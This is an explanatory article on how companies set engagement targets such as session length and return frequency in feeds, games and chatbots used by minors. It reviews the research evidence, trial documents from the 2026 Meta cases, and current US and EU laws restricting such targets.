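# Regulating engagement targets in digital products used by minors

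## How products are steered towards longer and more frequent use

Companies that run social media feeds, video apps, games and AI chatbots can measure how long each person uses the product and how often they come back. An engagement target is a measure of use like these that a company or its software tries to increase. Lawmakers have begun to restrict such targets for users under 18. Most of their rules date from 2025 and 2026, some are still proposals, and opponents are challenging others in court. Researchers disagree about how much the targets harm young people.

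Anyone writing a rule on engagement targets has to know where the target is, because it may be outside the algorithm. It can be in the goals managers set for staff, the test a change must pass before release, the quantity engineers train a model to predict or maximise, the behavioural data they feed to that model, or the features users see, such as autoplay, notifications and streaks. A company can remove the target from one of these places and keep it in the other four.

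### Why companies want more use

Most large social media services earn their money from advertising. *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design*, a primer for judges (Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, 2026), describes how software runs an auction among advertisers when a user opens the app and scrolls. The software picks the winner by the size of the bid and the likelihood that this user will respond. A longer visit means more auctions and more data about the user, which also earn the company money. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told a federal jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026 that "they are not going to make any money" if users step away from the product (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). Béjar was a witness for the four states that are suing Meta, and the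 company rejects their claims.

Subscription businesses also have reason to encourage frequent use, even though the fee is the same for ten minutes a month as for ten hours and heavy users cost more to serve. A subscriber who has stopped opening the app is likely to cancel, and regular visits are an early sign of renewal. Free users with a daily habit are more likely to buy a paid plan. Companies that sell items in games have a further reason, because every visit is another chance to make a sale. A ban on advertising to minors would therefore weaken one motive for engagement targets but would not affect the others.

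### Session length and return frequency

Session length is the time a user stays in one continuous visit. To compute it, a firm has to decide when a visit ends. A teenager who leaves a video app for a minute to answer a message and then returns has made either one visit or two, depending on the gap the firm allows. The term's meaning also varies. *WatchLens* (2026), which presents a research platform for experiments with video recommendation, defines a session as the continuous span between entering and leaving, but uses "session length" for the number of videos watched in that span and "cumulative watch time" for the minutes. If a rule uses the term "session length" without specifying a unit, the company can choose whether to count minutes or videos.

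Return frequency is how often a user comes back, for example in visits per day or active days per month. Short-video firms often measure it with seven-day lifetime (LT7), which is roughly the number of days in a week that a user is active. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports LT7 as its retention metric, alongside time in the app and watch time, and classes all three as "user satisfaction". Very small changes in LT7 matter commercially. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) equates a gain of 0.162% in LT7 with about one million additional daily users.

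The total time a person spends on a product in a day is the number of visits multiplied by their average length, so daily use can rise even as visits get shorter. A 14-year-old might open an app 4 times a day for 15 minutes each. If the company then shortens its videos and sends more notifications, the same user might open the app 12 times a day for 6 minutes each. The average visit is now 60% shorter, but daily use has risen from 60 to 72 minutes. Under a rule that limits only the length of visits, this would count as an improvement. If a rule limits only the number of visits, a company can comply by making each visit longer.

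### Goals for staff

Most of what the public knows about internal goals comes from lawsuits against Meta. In a deposition for a New Mexico case, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company had treated time spent as "one of the major engagement goals" but had focused on other metrics since some point in 2017 (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, he testified in Los Angeles in a suit by a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, cited a statement to Congress that Instagram employees had no goals to increase time on the platform, and produced internal documents that seemed to contradict it. Zuckerberg answered that such goals had existed previously (Fortune, 2026).

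The Daily Journal reported that jurors also saw a later document, which projected that average daily use of Instagram would grow from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026 and listed these figures as "milestones". Zuckerberg denied that a milestone was the same as a goal. According to KQ2, he called the growth a result the company would expect if it did its work well, and he described time spent as a proxy for Instagram's success against competitors such as TikTok. He testified that he no longer wanted teams to have specific goals around time, because people will do more of whatever is valuable to them. Yet in a 2022 performance review, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said his primary goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens" (California Insider, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction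 Trial*). Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, were found liable, and the award totalled $6 million, as Fortune (2026) noted in August.

Plaintiffs' lawyers selected these documents, and most of those that show a focus on time spent date from 2017 or 2018, so they are not a representative sample of how Meta works now. The dispute over the word "milestone" is still useful to anyone drafting a rule. Staff who know that their superiors expect 46 minutes of use have much the same reason to increase use as staff with a formal goal of 46 minutes, and a rule against "goals" alone would encourage companies to use a different word.

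### The test before release

Large services rarely change anything for all users at once. They first run an A/B test, which gives the change to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. Because the users are chosen at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck can be attributed to the change. The company then decides whether to release the change based on measures it picked in advance. These include measures it hopes to raise and guardrail metrics, which must not get worse.

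*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the Russian social network VK tested a replacement for the part of its short-video ranking system that predicts watch time. For a month, 5% of live traffic used the new version and another 5% used the old one, with about 11 million requests a day in each group. VK then swapped the groups for two weeks to rule out effects of season and novelty. The product team had set the smallest effects it considered worthwhile, such as 5% for the number of videos per session. Videos per session rose by 9.26%, from 28.52 to 31.16. Total viewing time barely changed (−0.03%), dislikes fell by 8.34% and shares rose by 14.59%.

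VK's change clearly increased videos per session but left total viewing time unchanged. Its engineers interpreted this as fewer immediate skips and more videos that people wanted to watch, which is plausible and would be good for users. A regulator would count the change as an increase in engagement under a rule on videos per session, but not under a rule on total time. VK also listed total viewing time among its guardrail metrics, so a noticeable drop in viewing would count against releasing a change, even if it was good for the people who watched less.

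Companies can also judge protective features by their effect on engagement. Meta declined to turn on Instagram's "Take a Break" function by default for teenagers to avoid damaging "key metrics", according to Europa Press' *Meta evitó activar por defecto una protección para adolescentes en Instagram* (2026). At the Oakland trial, Mosseri said that a 2021 feature meant to help teenagers regulate their time had lower uptake than he had hoped and that he wished the company had fixed it sooner, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). A protection that few people turn on does little to reduce use, so the default setting matters more than the existence of the feature.

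Through release tests, a company can also steer a product towards engagement when none of its models has engagement as an objective. For example, the designers of an app with a purely chronological feed might try out button positions, notification texts and loading screens, and keep whichever versions raise time spent. After a year of such choices, the app would be better at keeping people using it, even though none of its software predicts or maximises anything. The same can happen with a game's rewards or a chatbot's tone. The short-video papers from 2026 report small gains in watch time, around 0.1% per change, but forty changes of that size would come to about 4% if their effects add up.

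The selection of product changes is also becoming automatic. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that propose a change to a recommender system, write the code, run the A/B test and redesign the change based on the results. In one case, the agents' second design raised watch time by 0.071% while the guardrail metrics for user experience stayed stable. Agents let a company test many more changes, so the metrics that decide which changes are released matter more.

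### What the model predicts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user is shown. It usually works in two steps. For every candidate item, a model predicts how this user would react: watch for so many seconds, like, reply, share, press "not interested". A formula then combines the predictions into a single score, and the items with the highest scores go to the top. The usual formula is a weighted sum,

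score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is a prediction for this user and this item, and each w is a weight that the company sets.

Suppose a feed has to order two videos. Its model predicts that the user will watch video A for 50 seconds and video B for 30 seconds. It also predicts the chance that the user would afterwards call each video worthwhile, which is 0.30 for A and 0.60 for B. A company can train this second prediction on survey answers. Which video comes first depends on how much weight the second prediction gets relative to watch time.

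| | Predicted watch time (seconds) | Chance of "worthwhile" | Score, watch time only | Score, weight 50 | Score, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 50 | 0.30 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Video B | 30 | 0.60 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Ranked by watch time alone, video A comes first. If the company adds 100 times the predicted chance that the user will call the video "worthwhile", B ranks first by 90 to 80. With a weight of 50, A still leads. A's watch time is 20 seconds longer and B's chance is 0.30 higher, so B overtakes A only when the weight exceeds about 67 (20 ÷ 0.30). A company could therefore truthfully say that its ranking takes users' own judgement into account even if that judgement hardly ever changes what they see.

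Real formulas have many more terms. X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its main feed and describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in the August 2026 version, copying a post's link had a weight of about 20, a reply 5, a follow 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. An unsigned blog post on the same code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions and finds a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. Fifty predicted seconds therefore add 0.2 to the score, as much as a 1% chance that the user copies the link. The weights for actions multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take them, not the number of likes or replies the post already has. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score much, so a weight alone does not show how much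 an action matters.

Published weights also go out of date. Discussing Twitter's 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute observed that platforms frequently adjust such weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 by December 2026. A statute that named particular weights would need frequent amendment.

Companies can optimize a model for return visits, just as they can for watch time. Engineers at Pinterest, where users save images called Pins, trained a model to predict whether a user would come back to a saved Pin within one day or within seven. They tested it for two months in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Total time spent per user also rose by 0.39%, although the new predictions did not cover time spent.

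These scores measure only what the company has chosen to include. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, ran 13 recommender systems on a public data set and rated how much the recommended videos explained or reasoned about their subjects. Systems with good engagement scores did little better on depth than a random selection of videos. The ratings came from a language model that read captions and transcripts, so they miss depth that is purely visual.

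### The data the model learns from

Predictions are learned from past behaviour, mostly from implicit signals, such as watch time or a pause on a post, which are treated as signs of a preference the user hasn't stated. An explicit signal is a preference the user states on purpose, for example by choosing a topic, answering a survey or pressing "not interested". De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) note in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that most platforms collect implicit signals. This is largely because implicit signals are more plentiful. Few viewers rate a video, but a full-screen feed where videos start automatically records a watch time for every video shown, as Gulevskaia and colleagues point out.

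The system uses these signals in a loop. It shows a post, records the reaction, updates its predictions and reorders the feed. Costello and colleagues stress that it treats pauses, scroll speed and rewatches as preferences even when they are incidental. If a girl stops at a video about dieting because it upsets her, the system records the same pause as if she had enjoyed it. It then shows her more videos on the subject, which give her more occasions to pause.

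The boundary between the two types of signal is not always clear. Gulevskaia and colleagues class likes, comments and shares as explicit feedback, whereas Costello and colleagues list likes and comments among the micro-behaviours that platforms interpret. A rule that lets a feed learn only from explicit signals therefore has to specify whether likes count as explicit. It also has to address proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for a forbidden one. A model that no longer optimises for watch time but still receives it as an input can still favour the videos that people watch longest.

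### The features users see

UNICEF's *How social media keeps children's attention*, an interview with the digital parenting expert Jacqueline Nesi, lists infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and counts such as streaks as features that make children stay longer and come back. Infinite scroll and autoplay lengthen sessions by removing the points at which a visit would naturally end. Notifications prompt new visits. A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets when the user misses one, which gives a child a reason to open the app on days they otherwise wouldn't. Nesi adds that children are still developing self-regulation and that adolescents may be more sensitive to social rewards such as likes.

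A streak needs no prediction and no personal data beyond a date, so a rule about recommender systems does not cover it. Conversely, removing autoplay would not stop a recommender system from lengthening sessions through its choice of videos. In a user study, *WatchLens* changed only how the software chose the next suggestions on the page where a video plays, and kept the interface, the pool of videos and the main feed the same. Suggestions similar to the current video produced longer sessions than diverse ones, with the largest relative difference in cumulative watch time.

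### Where a rule can act

Rules on staff goals can forbid targets, forecasts or bonuses tied to minors' time or visits and require the company to keep the relevant documents. Rules on releases can require wellbeing measures (measures of how use affects the user, such as sleep or regret) as guardrails, or bar a company from rejecting a protection for minors because use would fall. Rules on the model prohibit predicted use as an objective for minors' feeds or limit its weight in the score. Rules on data restrict the implicit signals that a minor's feed may learn from, usually with an exception for what the user has asked for. Rules on features can require companies to switch off autoplay and streaks, silence notifications at night or set default time limits. An inspector can check compliance with most of the feature rules using a test account, but checking the other four kinds requires access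 to the company's records or systems.

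## Deciding whether the evidence justifies a rule

The case for restricting engagement targets rests on three claims: that optimising for engagement makes people use a product more, that it gives them things they would not choose on reflection, and that it harms minors. Each needs its own evidence, because a feed could keep a teenager watching longer by finding videos she is glad to have seen, or it could waste an hour of her evening without doing lasting damage.

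Experiments on adults provide good evidence for the claim about use. There is also evidence that people get things they do not want, but it is uneven, and most of the evidence on harm to minors is correlational.

### Effects on the amount of use

The most direct test is to remove the ranked feed for randomly chosen users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on Facebook and Instagram, run in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 US election. Consenting users who were switched to reverse chronological order for three months spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there.

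Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching in both directions between X's ranked and chronological feeds, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they recruited US users of X through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average user from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Of those who switched, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

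Switching the ranked feed off had less effect than switching it on. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in political attitudes, and they explain it by the fact that people kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. If the same holds for how much people use the product, removing the ranked feed from a 16-year-old's existing account will change less than never including it in a new one.

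*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a holdout at Netflix, an experiment that keeps a randomly chosen group on an old version to measure the combined effect of many changes. It covered more than 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept an unchanged recommender system while the other received every improvement, and the improvements raised total viewing. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a statistical model of two million US users, that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

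None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the engagement target. X's ranked feed also adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, so switching to the chronological feed changes several things at once. Company release tests come closer because they can change one prediction and keep the rest the same. At Pinterest, adding a prediction of return visits raised total time spent by 0.39%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on what a rule removes, and regulators should be suspicious of any single figure for "the effect of the algorithm".

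### Why more use can mean more value or less

Zuckerberg's defence in the Los Angeles trial was that people do more of whatever is valuable to them. The plaintiff's lawyer, Lanier, asked him whether people also use something more if it is addictive, and Zuckerberg answered, "I'm not sure what to say to that" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). Both claims can be true, and it is difficult to tell whether people are using a product more because it is valuable to them or because it is addictive.

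*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the difficulty mathematically. It compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it in both cases.

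Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees items one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Only when an item fails to do so can the reflective self choose to leave. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as it is still interested.
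- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit then has two parts. At first the reflective self wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1−q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v−W. After that the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may carry on for another p/(1−p) items. These bring no value and cost W each. Adding the two parts gives

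expected items per visit = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected net value = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

A user who expects a negative total does not open the app. The table shows the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0.50 | 9 | 7 |
| Content that is harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
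| The most moreish content the user will put up with | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

In both of the middle two rows, visits grow from six items to nine. One change nearly doubles the user's benefit from a visit and the other cuts it by three quarters, but a company that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If the company keeps making the content more moreish, visits become longest at the point where the user gains nothing from them, and one more step makes the user quit. This would explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

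Moreishness can benefit users. Suppose that gripping videos are also more enjoyable, so that v rises from 2 to 2.8 as p goes from 0 to 1. With q still at 0.80, a visit lasts five items when p is 0, six when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.8. The net value of the visit rises from 5 to 6 and then falls to 4.2, so the engagement target works in the user's favour only up to a point.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants only to make its users happy. The company still fails because it mistakes what users do for what they want, so removing the advertising motive would not solve the problem. But the model is theoretical and has no estimates of the parameters p or q for any real feed. It also treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's true ones, which is a value judgement. Finally, it assumes that users can predict roughly how much they will get out of a visit, which is generous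 for a 13-year-old. A user who can't predict this could keep coming back even when the visits make her worse off.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents a later model with a sharper division between the two selves, in which the reflective self decides whether to start a session and the impulsive self determines how long it lasts. If that were right, return frequency would be a much better sign of value than session length, and a rule could treat targets for return frequency more leniently. Notifications and streaks make this doubtful, since companies design them to prompt visits that the user had not planned.

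### Whether people want what the ranking selects

To learn what users think of the posts they see, someone has to ask them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study that did this with 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers mixed these with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

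Participants rated tweets from the engagement ranking slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The engagement ranking also made readers angrier (0.27) and a little happier (0.12). So it did not fill people's feeds with posts they disliked, but it served them worse on politics, where anger produces replies.

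Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by people's stated preferences. Anger and hostility towards political opponents fell, but mainly because tweets from the reader's opponents disappeared. This part of the study was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per person, but it suggests that ranking by what users say they want can also cause problems, such as hiding opposing views.

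In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared feeds with people's values instead of their ratings. They recruited 715 US users of X in autumn 2024, recorded how important each person considered values such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. A replication again found a mismatch for Democrats but a very slight match for Republicans.

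The study's data on likes, reposts and replies may matter more to a rule-maker. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats went slightly against their values, presumably because people reply to posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues note that X weights predicted replies more heavily than predicted likes, by a factor of up to 27 in the code that Twitter published in 2023. They suspect a loop in which users argue with a post and are then shown more like it. They have not tested this causally, and their behavioural data came from only 149 participants. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues more generally that behavioural data from fast-moving feeds mostly record quick emotional reactions, so algorithms learn those reactions.

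Other research has tested whether people want to spend the time at all. *Digital Addiction*, a 2022 paper by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants who were paid to use social media less for a few weeks kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Others received a tool that let them limit their own future use if they chose. This group's use of the apps fell by about 16%, which is hard to explain if people were already spending only as much time as they wanted.

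Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The figure depends on their economic model, but the behaviour they observed does not. They also found that people were partly unaware of these problems, which undermines the assumption that users leave once an app stops being worth their time.

Surveys support the same conclusion. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) cites one in which 64% of smartphone users felt they overused their devices and 60% wanted to change their habits. In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2024, 45% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they spent too much time on social media. Surveys are weaker evidence than an experiment because people may report what they think they should do rather than what they want, but the Pew responses do come from minors.

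Milli and Allcott recruited only adults, and neither Gauthier nor Epstein studied teenagers as a group. Three of these four studies concern Twitter or X, a mostly text-based service with a lot of political content. A 14-year-old watching short videos is in a different situation. The psychology gives reason to expect a wider gap between impulse and reflection at that age, but these experiments did not measure it.

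### Evidence on harm to minors

The most useful study of adolescents for this purpose appeared in *JAMA* in June 2025. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues followed 4,285 American children for four years from an average age of ten. They distinguished total screen time from addictive use, which meant signs such as craving, distress when the child could not use the device, and failed attempts to cut down.

In one study, nearly a third of the children showed increasing addictive use of social media or mobile phones from about age 11. Children whose addictive use of social media increased were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as children whose addictive use stayed low (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85). Those with the highest levels of addictive use were 2.39 times as likely. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour.

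If Xiao and colleagues are right, hours of use are a poor measure of danger, and how a child uses the product matters more. This strengthens the case against features and targets that encourage compulsive use, but not the case for reducing minutes as an end in itself.

The study has two gaps that a company's lawyers would quickly find. It is observational, so unhappiness may have led children to use their phones compulsively instead of resulting from that use. It also contains no information about how any feed ranked its posts, so linking it to engagement targets requires assuming that optimising for engagement makes use more compulsive. The experiment by Allcott et al. makes that assumption plausible for adults by showing that use forms habits, but it did not vary what the apps optimised for.

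There is less randomised evidence on wellbeing, and it is less alarming. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on their participants' wellbeing. Experiments in which people give up social media altogether show slightly more effect. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the participants do not seem less happy afterwards, and some seem happier.

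A null result from such an experiment is weaker evidence of no effect than it appears. Cunningham (2023) examined the Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020, which found effects on political hostility of less than 0.03 standard deviations. Those experiments changed a person's feed but not their friends' feeds, and they measured the result after about six weeks in people who already had years of exposure. Cunningham guessed that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments detect. An experiment that gives a teenager a calmer feed while her classmates keep the old one could underestimate the effect for the same reason. But failing to rule out a large effect is not evidence of one, and Cunningham concluded from other evidence that social media was probably not the main cause of political hostility.

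### The sceptics' case

Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles court that he still agreed with his earlier statement that existing research had not proved the harm (Sentinel Colorado, 2026). Researchers with no stake in Meta have said similar things. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. That corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06, which is too weak to be useful for predicting an individual child's wellbeing.

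The figure is an average over every kind of use, from homework to video calls with grandparents, so it can hide serious harm to a small group. It is consistent with the *JAMA* study, in which total screen time predicted nothing. The figure does rule out the simple argument that because teenagers spend many hours online and many are unhappy, the hours must be the cause.

Reverse causation is a harder problem. The plaintiff in Los Angeles said that early use of social media had worsened her depression. Huamani and Ortutay report that lawyers for Meta and YouTube answered that she had turned to the platforms to cope with a turbulent home life. Population data suggest that both can happen. In a 2022 analysis of about 17,000 young people in Britain, Orben and colleagues found that more social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and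 15. A fall in life satisfaction also predicted more use later, regardless of age or sex.

If distress leads teenagers to use a product more, a smaller share of that distress can be attributed to the product. The engagement target would still be a concern, because software that learns from watch time would still count an unhappy teenager's long sessions as a sign of enthusiasm.

The best case for personalisation comes from the Netflix studies. Zielnicki and colleagues examined why users who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than the average user who is not. They attributed about 51% of the difference to users' existing tastes, 42% to targeting the people whom a recommendation would influence most, and only 7% to simply showing the title. Aridor and colleagues found that better recommendations moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles,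 as one would expect if the system had become better at finding what each person likes. In the two-selves model, such a system raises v and q, and viewers gain from watching more.

Both papers were written by Netflix employees and, in one case, a contractor, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users. Choosing a film for the evening is also more deliberate than letting the next clip play. Better evidence on value comes from shopping. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than showing everyone the same list of bestsellers, although some gained much more than others. A rule that banned personalisation for minors would remove benefits of this kind along with the harm.

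Teenagers report benefits too. In Pew's survey, 52% said social media made them feel they had people who could support them through tough times. Only 14% thought it had a negative effect on them, although 48% thought it had a negative effect on people their age. The US Surgeon General's advisory of May 2023, which was otherwise a warning, noted that online peer support can be especially important for marginalised young people, such as sexual and ethnic minorities. Rules that cut off contact or limit everyone's hours put that support at risk, but a rule about what the feed is designed to maximise need not do so if teenagers can still find their peers.

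### What the trial documents can prove

The trials of 2026 supplied evidence of what a company was trying to do, which academic studies lack. *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (Lee, 2026) reports that the early time-spent goals Zuckerberg admitted to in his New Mexico deposition covered teenagers, and that he set them as part of an effort to gain users and revenue. In Los Angeles, Lanier produced a 2016 email from Zuckerberg about raising time spent by 12% over three years. Zuckerberg answered "we changed that", according to Good Morning America (2026).

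Some of the documents concerned children below Instagram's minimum age of 13. WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* describes one from 2015 that estimated 30% of American 10- to 12-year-olds were using Instagram, and another that included a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent there. According to a 2020 document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.

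Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder suggests a ten-minute pause when a session passes a set length. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, told the Oakland jury that about 2 in every 1,000 weekly teenage users turned on the features against excessive use, which were off by default. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports his explanation that the reminder did not become the default because staff feared large declines in core metrics, and several levels of leadership would have had to explain the drop to their superiors.

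A reminder does not force anyone to leave, so if staff expected it to greatly reduce use, they must have thought that many teenagers would stop as soon as something gave them the chance. That is what one would expect if those teenagers, on reflection, already wanted to end their visits. But Volichenko described a fear, not a measured effect, and an irritating pop-up can also drive away people who are enjoying themselves.

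Documents like these show that managers wanted more of teenagers' time and believed design could get it. They do not show how much extra time any goal produced, whether the teenagers regretted it or whether it made them ill. Children who sign up to Facebook two years before they are allowed to are probably keener than most, so the figure on 11-year-olds' loyalty may reflect that keenness rather than the product's effect on them. The evidence also comes from a single company, and what was true of Meta in 2016 may not hold for a game studio or chatbot developer in 2026.

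The court outcomes do not close these gaps. The Los Angeles verdict concerned one young woman. In New Mexico, a judge said Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million, and Meta said it would appeal. The Oakland trial ended before the jury could decide. On 26 August 2026 Meta reached a settlement with 52 attorneys general, which then still needed court approval. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and did not admit wrongdoing, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). A settlement that large shows Meta thought the risk of losing was serious, but a company can settle for many reasons.

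### How much proof to require

Most of the public argument about these rules is over whether to require proof of safety or proof of harm. In 2023, two American bodies reviewed much the same research with different standards. The Surgeon General, looking for proof of safety, wrote that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, looking for proof of harm, wrote that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The two findings are compatible because evidence can be too weak to prove either safety or harm.

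A regulator who takes the precautionary view needs a credible mechanism, signs of serious harm to some children, and a remedy that does little damage if the fear turns out to be wrong. The two-selves model and the experiment on self-control provide a mechanism, and the *JAMA* study provides signs of harm. Some remedies would do little damage: forbidding staff goals for minors' screen time takes nothing from a teenager, and a default break reminder takes only a few seconds. For anyone who accepts precaution at all, the existing evidence is enough to justify measures like these. It is much weaker support for a ban on personalisation, which would make recommendations worse, or for a limit on hours, because total time is the measure with the weakest link to harm. Courts apply their own tests, which can be stricter.

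A sceptic would ask for an experiment on minors that compares the same feed with and without the engagement target. It would run for months and measure outcomes the researchers had specified in advance, such as sleep and distress. Ideally, it would cover whole schools or friendship groups, to deal with Cunningham's objection. The request is reasonable, but outsiders can hardly meet it, because only the company can change the objective of its own feed. Netflix's holdout shows that a large service can routinely keep a control group for two months. As long as companies do not run such tests on minors, or do not publish the results, a legislature that waits for proof gives them a reason to avoid producing it. The legislature could instead order the experiment first, or pass a modest rule with a review date and require the data in the meantime.

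The argument for regulating targets as well as harmful content is that content rules miss some problems. They are the right tool where a single post does damage, for instance by encouraging self-harm. But they do not address a visit that goes on too long because each of a hundred harmless videos led to the next. They also do not cover ranking, which had its own effect in the studies of Twitter and X. Epstein and colleagues compared posts from the same followed accounts and found that the algorithm promoted those that fitted the user's values least.

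The same research is evidence against forbidding all use of behavioural data. Participants in the Twitter study slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, and Netflix's viewers watched more when the matching improved. Engagement is least reliable as a measure of what people want when they react to things they dislike or keep watching after they have had enough. The evidence is therefore strongest for a rule that stops a company from counting minors' extra time as a success without checking whether they wanted to spend it.

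## Writing a rule on what a feed may learn from and aim at

Lawmakers have tried three ways of keeping engagement targets out of minors' feeds. A data ban forbids companies from using a minor's personal information to choose or order posts. A signal ban allows personal information in general but forbids or demotes implicit signals such as watch time. An aim ban forbids ranking posts to increase use, whatever data the company has. Each ban leaves the company something else to maximise, which in some cases is still watch time.

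| Text | Type | Users protected | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Data ban | Under 18 | Final rules of 29 July 2026; takes effect on 25 January 2027 |
| California, SB 976 | Data ban | Under 18 | Passed in 2024; in force, appeal pending |
| California, AB 1709 | Data ban | Under 16 | Signed on 10 September 2026; under challenge in court |
| Minnesota, HF 4138 | Data ban | Under 16 | Bill text of 12 May 2026, with a start date of 1 July 2027 |
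| EU guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act | Signal ban | Under 18 | Published in July 2025; not binding |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 10 | Signal ban | Under 18 | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |
| European Parliament resolution | Aim ban | Minors | Adopted on 26 November 2025; not binding |

### Bans on personal data

California and New York passed the first laws of this kind in 2024, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Illinois's HB 5511 takes the same approach.

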